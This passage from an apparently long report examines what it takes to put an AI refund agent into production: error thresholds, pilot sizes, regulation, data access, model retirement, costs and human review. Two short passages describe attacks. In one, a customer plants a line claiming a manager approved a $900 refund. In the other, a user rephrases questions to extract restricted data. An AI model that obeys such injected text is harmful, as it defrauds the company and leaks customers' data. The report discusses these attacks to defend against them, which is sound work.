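Managers also have personal reasons to be strict. They can question and retrain a clerk who makes a mistake, but the blame for an agent's mistake is likely to fall on whoever approved the agent. That person gains little from saving the company $5.50 per request but could lose a promotion over one embarrassing refund, so they may demand a lower error rate than would be best for the company.

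### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than staff

Refusing an agent that already makes fewer mistakes than the clerks is expensive. Suppose a mistake costs $500 whoever makes it, and the agent gets 1.5% of requests wrong while the clerks get 2% wrong. If the retailer insists on an error rate of 0.5% and keeps the clerks, it spends an extra $550,000 a year on handling requests. The clerks also make 500 more mistakes a year than the agent would have, which costs the retailer another $250,000 and leaves more customers with wrong decisions. Nobody is likely to notice these losses, since the clerks' mistakes are part of normal business.

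Most reasons for a stricter standard belong in the estimate of L, the loss per error. If the retailer has already included the expected cost of lawsuits, bad publicity and rare disasters in L, lowering the threshold for the same reasons counts them twice. The exception is a loss that could bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't make up the loss with later gains.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They note that programmers widely use AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They suggest that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

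The cost formula supports the general rule but not the example. An unreviewed agent with a 10% error rate would save the retailer money if each mistake cost $50, but lose money if each cost $500. Autonomy matters because it removes a chance to catch mistakes, but some mistakes cost too little to be worth catching.

It makes more sense to apply the human standard, adjusted for costs, to ordinary mistakes and a much stricter one to severe mistakes. The retailer might let the agent get 3% of small refunds wrong but forbid it to refund more than a customer spent. Ordinary software can enforce that limit exactly, so the retailer doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow it.

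### Why a small pilot can't prove a strict threshold

A company that chooses a strict threshold must show that its system meets it, and most pilots are too small to show this. Suppose an agent handles n requests without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

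| Error rate the company wants to rule out | Requests needed, with no mistakes | Cost of checking them at $6 each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% or more | About 100 | $600 |
| 1% or more | About 300 | $1,800 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | $18,000 |
| 0.01% or more | About 30,000 | $180,000 |

An agent that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the third row, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 requests. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it has a 26% chance. The retailer could plan a test that allows one mistake, but that test would need about 4,700 requests.

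A pilot with a few mistakes may not settle the question either. If the agent gets four out of 200 requests wrong, its measured error rate is 2%, the same as the clerks', but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. At $50 per mistake, the retailer needs no more evidence, because even 5% is well below the 13% threshold. At $500, the threshold is 3.1%, which lies inside the range, so the retailer can't tell from the pilot whether the agent is reliable enough. At $5,000, the agent's error rate can't exceed the clerks' by more than 0.11 percentage points. If the agent were exactly as accurate as the clerks, the retailer would have to check about 44,000 decisions for an even chance of proving that the agent met the threshold. At $6 each, the checks would cost more than $260,000. This assumes that the retailer knows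 the clerks' error rate exactly.

These calculations also assume that the test requests are independent and resemble future ones. Repeated runs of the same request therefore don't count as separate cases, and 3,000 requests from an ordinary autumn are weak evidence of how reliable the system will be during the rush of returns after Christmas.

The people checking an agent's decisions need to make mistakes less often than the agent is allowed to. If they wrongly mark one correct decision in 500 as a mistake, a perfect agent will appear to have an error rate of 0.2% and will probably fail a test that allows only 0.1%. A company that sets a 0.1% limit should therefore check whether its reviewers are accurate enough to identify an agent that meets it.

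### What regulators and companies require

Aviation has some of the strictest numerical targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also say that SIL 4, a demanding level in an international standard for safety equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. They don't specify whether that is per hour or per use, so the figure can't be compared directly with an error rate per refund.

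Nobody could prove by testing alone that the aviation target had been met, because that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Engineers in such fields also analyse how a system could fail and estimate the probability of each failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that American regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing under the same conditions. Determinism makes the analysis easier, but language models often lack it.

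Makers of industrial products face the same difficulty when they want to use AI in safety-related work. They first have to *qualify* a tool, which means documenting what it does and where it fails. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. One company under safety regulation had built an experimental risk-assessment system in which several agents broke down the ways a product could malfunction, rated how severe each would be, and produced a table of requirements.

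The system's output varied, so nobody could document the limits of its behaviour, and the company couldn't qualify it for safety-related use. One participant said that users in safety-related fields need to know "the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". An average error rate would not meet this need, because it doesn't show where mistakes will occur.

A company may not even be able to measure such a system's error rate. The retailer can check each refund against its written policy, but a risk assessment has no established correct answer, and experienced engineers may disagree about how severe a malfunction would be. Code is easier to check because engineers can run it, but Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that automated tests caught particular faults without establishing that the code did what its developers intended.

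The companies therefore relied on human judgement, and participants described requirements for reviewers and documentation rather than for error rates. One safety-regulated company required two people to review code. Another had to keep old versions of its models so that it could reproduce earlier results, and its contracts with outside suppliers might have to cover this. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and relied on their accounts, so the interviews explain the difficulty better than they show how common it is.

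Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies set minimum scores for consistency and predictability before moving a customer service agent from a pilot to production. They warn that teams can tune a system to reach the required scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

Banks have long had guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. Such a model is usually a statistical tool, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. In April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that American regulators had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other banking regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

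The guidance refers to each bank's own performance thresholds rather than setting a maximum error rate, and recommends closer oversight of models that affect more money or serve more important purposes. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems using their own risk management. A bank that wants to release a refund agent therefore won't find an official reliability threshold in the guidance. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, the regulators planned at the time of publication to request information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

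In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

This agrees with the cost formula, in which the threshold depends on the loss from a mistake, not on the type of software. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that banks may adjust their thresholds to a system's autonomy and expected variability as well as to the consequences of failure. It also says that banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

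Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standard. A bank may consider, among other factors, whether it can reverse a decision. It could therefore justify a higher error rate for account credits it can reverse than for transfers it can't, but it would have to choose both error rates itself and be ready to explain them to an examiner.

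## Connecting the system to company data, software and budgets

An agent can meet its reliability threshold in a test environment and still be months away from issuing a real refund. In production it has to work with live records, old software and customers who may try to trick it. It also depends on a language model that the supplier can change or withdraw.

### Finding records and respecting access rights

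The model has no information about an order until the program around it looks the order up and adds the result to the model's input, a step engineers call *retrieval*. Live records make this harder because one customer may have two accounts, an order may have shipped in three parcels, and a shared drive may hold four versions of the returns policy. If the search finds last year's policy, the model will probably apply it and produce a well-written but wrong decision instead of an error message.

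*Why Most AI Pilots Never Reach Production* (Denchev, 2026) describes an off-the-shelf tool that returned 370 records for a business question when the right number was 21,314. The tool had queried the wrong table and dropped a filter. Denchev's firm, Lexis Solutions, built a replacement for its client Barton Malow, a construction company. The replacement first looks up which tables the company has approved and how to combine them, and it uses ordinary software for arithmetic. It gave better answers than the off-the-shelf tool in 62% of cases. The article is sponsored content, so the seller chose the example.

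The retailer can use the same remedy by fetching orders through a fixed query and keeping a single current policy, which requires someone with the authority to delete the other three versions. *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability* (Ettinger, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 experts in late 2024, lists weak data governance (unsettled rules about who looks after which data) among the obstacles to adopting generative AI.

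The agent must also not retrieve data that its user isn't allowed to see. Denchev describes a common shortcut in which a pilot reaches the company's data through one shared account with broad access and relies on the model's instructions to keep restricted data secret. A user can rephrase a question until the model reveals that data, so security teams refuse to release such a system beyond a small trusted group. At Barton Malow, the assistant queries the data with each user's own credentials, so the database returns only records that the user may see. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the agent should take the customer's identity from the login and never from the message. Otherwise, anyone who types in another person's order number could learn that person's address.

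This remedy works only if the existing permissions are correct. An assistant that searches every folder its user may open will find a salary list that somebody saved in the wrong folder. Some old systems have no permissions for individual users. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes a global bank that built a capable compliance assistant in a weekend. The bank then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to fit the assistant to its access rules and scattered old data before giving up.

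### Making payments through old software

Many company systems were built when only people used them. A clerk can type a refund into a form and call someone if an odd message appears, but an agent needs a connection that accepts requests from other programs, which an old system may not have. The system may also update its records only at night, so a parcel returned at noon is still listed as missing when the agent checks at three.

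The most expensive fault is the double payment. The agent requests a refund, and the payment system pays it but replies too late, so the agent treats the request as failed and tries again. The error goes unnoticed until accountants compare the refunds with the bank statement. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to each refund so that the payment system can ignore repeated requests. If an old payment system can't do this, engineers put a small program in front of it that records the numbers and allows the agent only a few operations.

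Buyers care whether AI tools connect to their existing software. One told Challapally and colleagues that nobody would use a tool that did not connect to Salesforce, a widely used customer-records program, or the company's internal systems.

### Confidential data and hidden instructions

When the agent handles a request, it may send a customer's name, address and complaint to the company that runs the model. One buyer told Challapally and colleagues, "I can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model." Legal reviewers usually raise such problems before any data has leaked. They ask in which country the supplier processes the data, how long it keeps them, and whether it trains models on them. They should ask the same questions about the retailer's own logs, because developers often keep full copies of conversations to investigate faults.

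A company can negotiate a contract that forbids training on its data, choose a supplier with computers in the right region, remove card numbers from messages before sending them, or run a model on its own machines. Each option has drawbacks. For example, removing details may take out information the model needs, and models small enough to run in-house are usually weaker.

Incoming messages carry a different danger, called *prompt injection*. The model receives its instructions, the returns policy and the customer's message as text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A customer might add a line saying that a manager has already approved a $900 refund, or the line could be in an attached document that the customer has never read. If the attack works, the refund looks ordinary in the records.

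Filters and better-trained models stop many of these attacks, but a company can't count on them to stop every one, so it also has to limit what a successful attack can do. The payment software can check that the order exists, that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the refund is no larger than the price paid. If access is also limited to that customer's records, the attacker can at most get a refund on a real purchase that the policy should have ruled out. Costa lists exposure to prompt injection among the risks a company must control before launch, but gives no figures on how often it delays a release.

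### When the supplier changes the model

A company's connection to an AI model needs further work when the model changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, warns that suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update them without listing the changes. It recommends treating a change of model as a full release. One customer query may pass through separate model calls to check safety, classify the request and write the answer, and the team has to test each call again.

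Many developers stop using a retired AI model only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Not every late change means that an application broke. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed only 40% of them as repairs to working systems, and some of the other applications were probably not in use. Public projects also include hobby projects that nobody is obliged to maintain, so the share of late changes may well be lower at companies.

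How much notice a provider gives seems to matter a great deal. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had notice periods of 60 to 114 days, were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Some failures were also silent because the software caught the error and kept running, as in a dog-breed identification application that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

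Switching to a better model can introduce new errors even when it is done on time. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied *negative flips*, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In one programming test, after each of five updates, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old one had solved. These were small open models, and newer ones may have fewer negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured a regression rate of only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash when they judged search results, though a different set of instructions produced much higher rates for nearly all model families.

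If an update turned even 2.3% of the retailer's decisions from right to wrong, it would create 2,300 new mistakes a year, more than the clerks make in total.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a company replaces the model behind a product. It describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, changed the model in a system that answers 5.3 million queries a month, mainly for call-centre staff. Verint has had to make such changes about once a year. Its internal review first rejected many models over bias, licensing, cost or the country in which they would process data. Of the 11 that remained, two could not reliably produce the output format the product needs, three more were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow.

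Verint used another language model to grade most of the answers, and the grader made mistakes too. On questions about customer-service documents, it accepted about 90% of right answers but also 38% of wrong ones. Because that gap is only about 52 points, a ten-point difference in accuracy between two models shows up as about five points in the grader's scores. Three people therefore graded 146 answers by hand, and Casey and colleagues used the results to correct the grader's scores and estimate their uncertainty.

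Casey and colleagues estimated that all five remaining models were more accurate than the old one. The most accurate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was in the highest price band and was available in only one of the four non-US regions that Verint lists. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, which was available in all four regions at a low price, and used Nova 2 Lite where the system had to process files.

### Four barriers in software development

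Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 software companies and found modest use of agents, even though such companies should find these problems easier than most because they employ the people who can fix them. They placed each company on a scale by the most advanced practice it had in production.

| Level | Name | What happens in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
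| 0 | Individual use | Staff use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1 | AI assistants | The company provides tools that help write, explain and debug code | 7 |
| 2 | Task agents | Agents handle limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults | 4 |
| 3 | Collaborative AI | People direct several agents that pass work to one another across stages of development | 1 |
| 4 | System builders | Agents produce complete software from a general description | 0 |
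| 5 | Self-optimizing AI | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software on their own | 0 |

Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace the gap to four barriers.

*Context management* is the difficulty of giving an agent the right information when code, requirements and regulations are stored in separate places and exceed what the model can read at once. One company found that ordinary retrieval answered direct questions about well-organised documents but failed on questions that spanned several sources. Searching with a map of how the documents relate worked better, but staff had to define the search's limits for each use.

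Models also performed poorly on proprietary content, such as a company's own programming languages and hardware tools, which rarely appear in their training data. One participant said it was unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information".

The third barrier, *non-determinism and qualification*, kept the risk-assessment system described earlier out of safety-related work. The fourth, *data confidentiality*, makes the others worse because companies that could not send code outside often had to use smaller local models, which participants considered less capable.

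Some limited uses did well. One company reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. The only company at Level 3 had most of its work on one cloud platform and few old systems. That fits the idea that connections are the main obstacle, but a single company can't establish it. The study also contains little about customer service, where the retailer can check a refund against a written policy.

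### What a finished refund costs

Suppliers charge for models by the *token*, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Tokens have become much cheaper. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay fell 41% between March and September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token price indexes had fallen sharply.

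One in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs constrained their organisation's use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues explain that token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. After a 41% price cut, a company's bill still rises if it uses over 69% more tokens.

Agents can increase usage far more than that. A chatbot might read 2,000 tokens and answer once. An agent that takes ten steps usually rereads the whole history at each step. If it starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, it reads 65,000 in total, more than 30 times as many as the chatbot. Suppliers often charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the extra cost.

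The highest bills come mostly from programming. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the businesses using AI most heavily spend about $7,500 per employee each month, and that Uber capped its spending at $1,500. In McKinsey's survey, the high performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents. A cost limit can therefore be a sign of heavy, useful work. Sixty percent of all respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the coming year.

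The useful figure for the retailer is the cost of a finished request. Suppose the $0.50 it pays the supplier covers one attempt, and ordinary software rejects attempts that are incomplete or break a rule. The agent tries each request at most twice. If both attempts are rejected, a clerk handles the request for the usual $6. The table compares this agent with one that uses a model at half the price. All the figures are invented.

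| | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail the first attempt | 20% | 40% |
| Requests that fail both attempts | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of first attempts, per request | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Cost of second attempts | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of clerks' work | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Maintenance and monitoring | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total per finished request | $2.20 | $2.55 |

The cheaper model costs more overall because it leaves more work for the clerks. A common shortcut is to divide the price of an attempt by its success rate, which gives only 63 cents for the stronger model. That figure leaves out maintenance and assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but requests that fail once tend to be harder. Wrong decisions that pass the software's checks would add to both totals.

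At $2.20 per request, the agent is still much cheaper than a clerk, but it saves $3.80 per request instead of the $5.50 expected from the pilot. If connecting the agent to the company's systems costs $600,000, the retailer recovers the money in 19 months rather than 13. Halving the price of tokens would lower the total by only 14%.

### Buying or building

A company can avoid some of this work by buying a finished product. Challapally and colleagues found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about twice as often as tools built in-house. They acknowledge that the companies that chose partners may have differed from the others in skill or willingness to take risks.

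The comparison is also uneven because the higher rate covers partnerships that used customised tools able to learn, while the lower one covers internally built tools in general. Buyers had usually rejected many products before a pilot began. One technology chief had seen dozens of demonstrations and found only one or two useful. Internal projects may not face such competition. Companies also tend to build their own tools when nobody sells what they need, so their staff take on the more unusual tasks.

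One of the report's tables suggests that the figures are shares of all deployments. If so, the advantage of partnerships could be much larger, because Challapally and colleagues saw far more internal projects than partnerships. If there were three times as many internal projects, and partnerships produced two-thirds of deployments, a partnership would be six times as likely to succeed as an internal project, rather than twice as likely.

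McKinsey's survey seems to show companies moving the other way. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The figure covers all kinds of software, and it counts decisions not to buy, so it doesn't measure whether the replacements worked. Both findings can be true, particularly since coding agents improved greatly in the year between the two studies.

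Coding agents can quickly write a connection to the order database, a simulated payment service or a thousand test cases. People still have to decide who may see which records, persuade the legal department, and settle which returns policy is current. A company that speeds up only the programming may reach its access review sooner and with more projects, as the bank in Costa's example did after one weekend.

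Maintenance costs often favour buying a tool over building one. Suppose that replacing a retired model costs the retailer $40,000 in testing each year, or 40 cents per request. A supplier that spreads the same work over 40 similar customers needs to charge each only one cent per request. Verint's customers benefit this way because Verint tests the new model for dozens of companies at once. But a purchased tool can still be worse. A lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis product, but that she preferred to draft with ChatGPT.

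The retailer should probably look for a refund product first, because thousands of shops handle refunds in much the same way. It has a better reason to build its own system if its returns policy is so unusual that a supplier would have to write most of the software from scratch.

### Whether the model is ever the problem

People who sell integration often say that the model is not what holds projects back. Denchev writes that it is "rarely the problem". Costa calls it a mistake to blame most failures on models that aren't capable enough, and instead describes a "deployment wall" of six stages, from choosing a model to realising business value, with some projects dropping out at each.

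Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and based the theory on personal experience of such projects. Costa acknowledges that this evidence is non-random and that several of the paper's charts are illustrative. Such experience is a good source of ideas about where projects get stuck, but it can't show how often each cause occurs.

The theory's fit with the 5% success rate is weak evidence for it, because other combinations of stages and pass rates fit equally well. About 5% of projects survive if 61% pass each of six stages, or if 47% pass each of four. Costa also takes the 5% figure from Challapally and colleagues but reports their sample as 150 interviews and about 350 survey responses, more than double its actual size.

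The bank's failure doesn't show that the model was good enough, either. The bank abandoned its assistant over access rights before the general release, so nobody learned how well the model would have coped with live data and ordinary users.

Challapally and colleagues also maintain that model quality is not the main cause, yet concerns about the quality of model output ranked second among the barriers their respondents reported. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) points out that they blame poor fit rather than technology, while also complaining that the tools fail to learn. Learning from feedback depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, so the two explanations overlap.

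Verint's tests come closest to separating the effect of the model from the effect of its connections. Casey and colleagues gave different models the same questions and source texts, with nearly identical instructions. On the customer-service questions, the weakest candidate was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the old model, and the strongest was about 13 points more accurate. The choice of model alone changed accuracy by about 22 points in a system whose connections already worked. Most of these models were small or are now old, and the gap between today's leading models may be narrower on such a simple task.

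The claim is more convincing if it is about what stops projects first. A company with a good test can replace a weak model in weeks, whereas cleaning up ten years of access rights can take most of a year. But confidentiality rules or cost may force the company to use a weaker model, and then the two problems are hard to separate.

The retailer can find out which problem it has by manually giving the model the correct order records and policy for 100 requests that the agent got wrong. If the model now decides 80 of them correctly, most of the errors came from retrieval, and a better model would be a poor use of money. If the model still gets 80 wrong, the retailer should rewrite the model's instructions or try another model before paying for more integration.

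## Deciding what people must check

An agent with good data and connections may still make too many mistakes to work alone. A company can still put it into production if people catch enough of those mistakes in time. This saves money only if checking takes much less time than doing the work and reviewers notice most of the mistakes, which they often fail to do in experiments.

### Ways to keep people involved

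Companies use several arrangements, often in combination. For the refund agent, they would work like this:

| Arrangement | How it works for refunds | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | The agent recommends a decision, and a clerk makes it and pays | Any mistake the clerk notices before payment | Clerk time on every request |
| Approval of each action | The agent asks before every search, change and payment | Early slips too, such as opening the wrong order | Up to ten interruptions per request |
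| Approval of risky actions only | The agent asks before any payment above $200 | Large wrong payments | Clerk time on a few requests |
| Escalation of low-confidence cases | The agent passes a request to a clerk when it is unsure | Mistakes that come with low confidence | Clerk time on part of the requests |
| Sampling afterwards | A clerk rechecks 300 random requests a month | Patterns of mistakes, after customers have felt them | Little time, but most individual mistakes stand |

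Limiting the agent to read-only advice gives strong protection because it has no permission to move money. A hidden instruction in a customer's message can at most produce bad advice, which the clerk may still reject.

Approving each action can be less useful, though it sounds stricter. If the agent takes ten steps per request, the clerks face a million approvals a year. Most are for small steps, such as a search for an order number, that look harmless even when the final decision is wrong. Requiring approval only for risky actions removes most of the interruptions, but someone has to define "risky" well. For example, a rule that covers only large payments would not alert a clerk when the agent wrongly refuses a customer.

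Sampling suits decisions that the company can reverse. The retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it may never recover a wrong payment. Sampling also shows how many mistakes get past the other checks.

Including a person is not enough to make any of these arrangements work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

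### How deployed agents use human review

Pan and colleagues give the fullest account of these compromises. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot.

Most of the agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can correct a mistake before it reaches a customer.

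People also did much of the evaluation. Of 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% had people judge the agent's output and 52% had another language model do so. Respondents could choose several methods, and the question covered development as well as production, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose every output a person approves. Even if the sample had been random, with 31 answers the true share using human judges could be from about 57% to 86%.

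Few teams had another way to tell whether their agent worked. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing versions on live users. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, such as existing software or staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. A team without a test set or a baseline can't show that its agent is safe to run unsupervised, so it keeps people checking the agent's work.

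One of the 20 agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores the confidence of each response. Experts see the low-confidence responses, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because this team gets little other feedback, and a mistake may show up only much later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

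Another agent helps engineers work out what has gone wrong in a live computer system and how urgent the problem is. It writes bug reports but cannot change the system. A similar agent recommends a repair, and an engineer carries it out. Some agents that write code have more freedom because they work in an isolated copy of the system and automated tests check the result before it goes live. Such tests are rarely available for refunds and insurance approvals.

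Teams could often accept waiting for a person because the agents were still much faster than the old process. Two-thirds of respondents allowed their agent minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background.

The sample limits what these results can prove. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional network, and they distributed the survey through events and online groups for agent builders. Most teams were in the Americas. The study set out to cover successful deployments, so failed projects are missing. If those projects relied on people just as heavily, human review doesn't explain why the others reached production. Agents can now work alone for much longer than they could in 2025, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date.

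### What a check is worth

Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of requests wrong and each mistake costs $500. Its error rate is far above the 3.1% threshold for working alone. A clerk costs $16 per request on average, with $6 for the work and $10 for mistakes, because clerks get 2% of requests wrong.

Now suppose a clerk reviews each of the agent's decisions before any money moves. In the pilot, clerks still spent ten minutes on each request. If the retailer displays the order, the policy and the recommendation side by side, a check might take four minutes and cost $2. The cost per request then depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the agent's mistakes that reviewers notice:

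| Catch rate | Fees and review | Loss from missed mistakes | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 80% | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 73% | $2.50 | $13.50 | $16.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $25.00 | $27.50 |

At a catch rate of 80%, the reviewed agent costs $3.50 less per request than a clerk. At 50%, it costs $11.50 more. The break-even rate is 73%.

This calculation leaves out the cost of redoing the cases that reviewers catch. If a clerk handles each one from scratch at the usual $16, the total at an 80% catch rate rises from $12.50 to $13.78, and the break-even rate rises to about 75%. Adding $1 per request for maintenance and monitoring raises the break-even rate to about 77%. Reviewers may also overrule correct decisions, which would raise it further.

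The length of a check matters almost as much as the catch rate. With the pilot's ten-minute checks, the reviewed agent would cost $15.50 at an 80% catch rate, not counting the cost of redoing cases, and nearly all of the saving would disappear. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) makes the same point about document work in finance. Where checking an answer is much cheaper than producing it, as when a tool copies a fee out of a fund prospectus, the tool can pay for itself even if a person checks everything, but it can't where checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

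### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

A catch rate of 73% may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is.

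The largest recent experiment suggests that the kind of mistake matters a lot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the values and planted the errors.

Workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Only four planted errors counted towards the results, so these rates partly reflect the particular tables used.

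A refund agent makes both kinds of mistake. It can copy the wrong amount, which a clerk can see on the screen, or misapply an exception in the returns policy. Suppose 70% of its mistakes are visible and clerks catch 80% of those, while the other 30% concern the policy and clerks catch 31%. Clerks then catch 65% of all mistakes, and the agent with review costs nearly $20 per request, more than having a clerk handle it. The retailer's clerks know its policy better than online workers know emissions rules, so they may catch more of the policy mistakes, but the retailer would have to measure this.

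Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced professionals too, though less often than inexperienced ones. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

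People checking code also missed many hidden defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

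In 79% of the failed attempts, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had missed something. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that a company should be wary of a four-minute check on complicated work, though it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more mistakes, because some of the extra time went on the repair itself.

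A clearer display may not be enough to help people catch more of an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways to show people what a web-browsing agent had done. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 participants, it helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and those who missed errors were more confident than with the old display. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

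Human checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This 88% drop is well above what the retailer needs. A misheard word often makes a sentence absurd, which may help people spot it. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. Checking is also slow. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

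A randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians simply copied an AI's assessments into their notes. Notes from physicians who had the AI's help were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. This is reassuring about blind copying in real clinics, but it doesn't show how many wrong assessments the physicians would have caught.

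The evidence therefore doesn't give companies a single rate they can use for how often reviewers catch mistakes. Reviewers do well when a mistake is visible on the page, but ordinary software can often catch those mistakes more cheaply. They do badly when they have to reconstruct the reasoning.

Obvious remedies may not help. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference. Requiring workers to enter the right value whenever they rejected an AI answer made them reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. The retailer should therefore avoid a form that lets a clerk approve a refund with one click but requires a written explanation to change it.

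### What happens after the fiftieth approval

Most experiments last about an hour, while a clerk might review a hundred decisions a day for months. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests for approval after seeing many of them.

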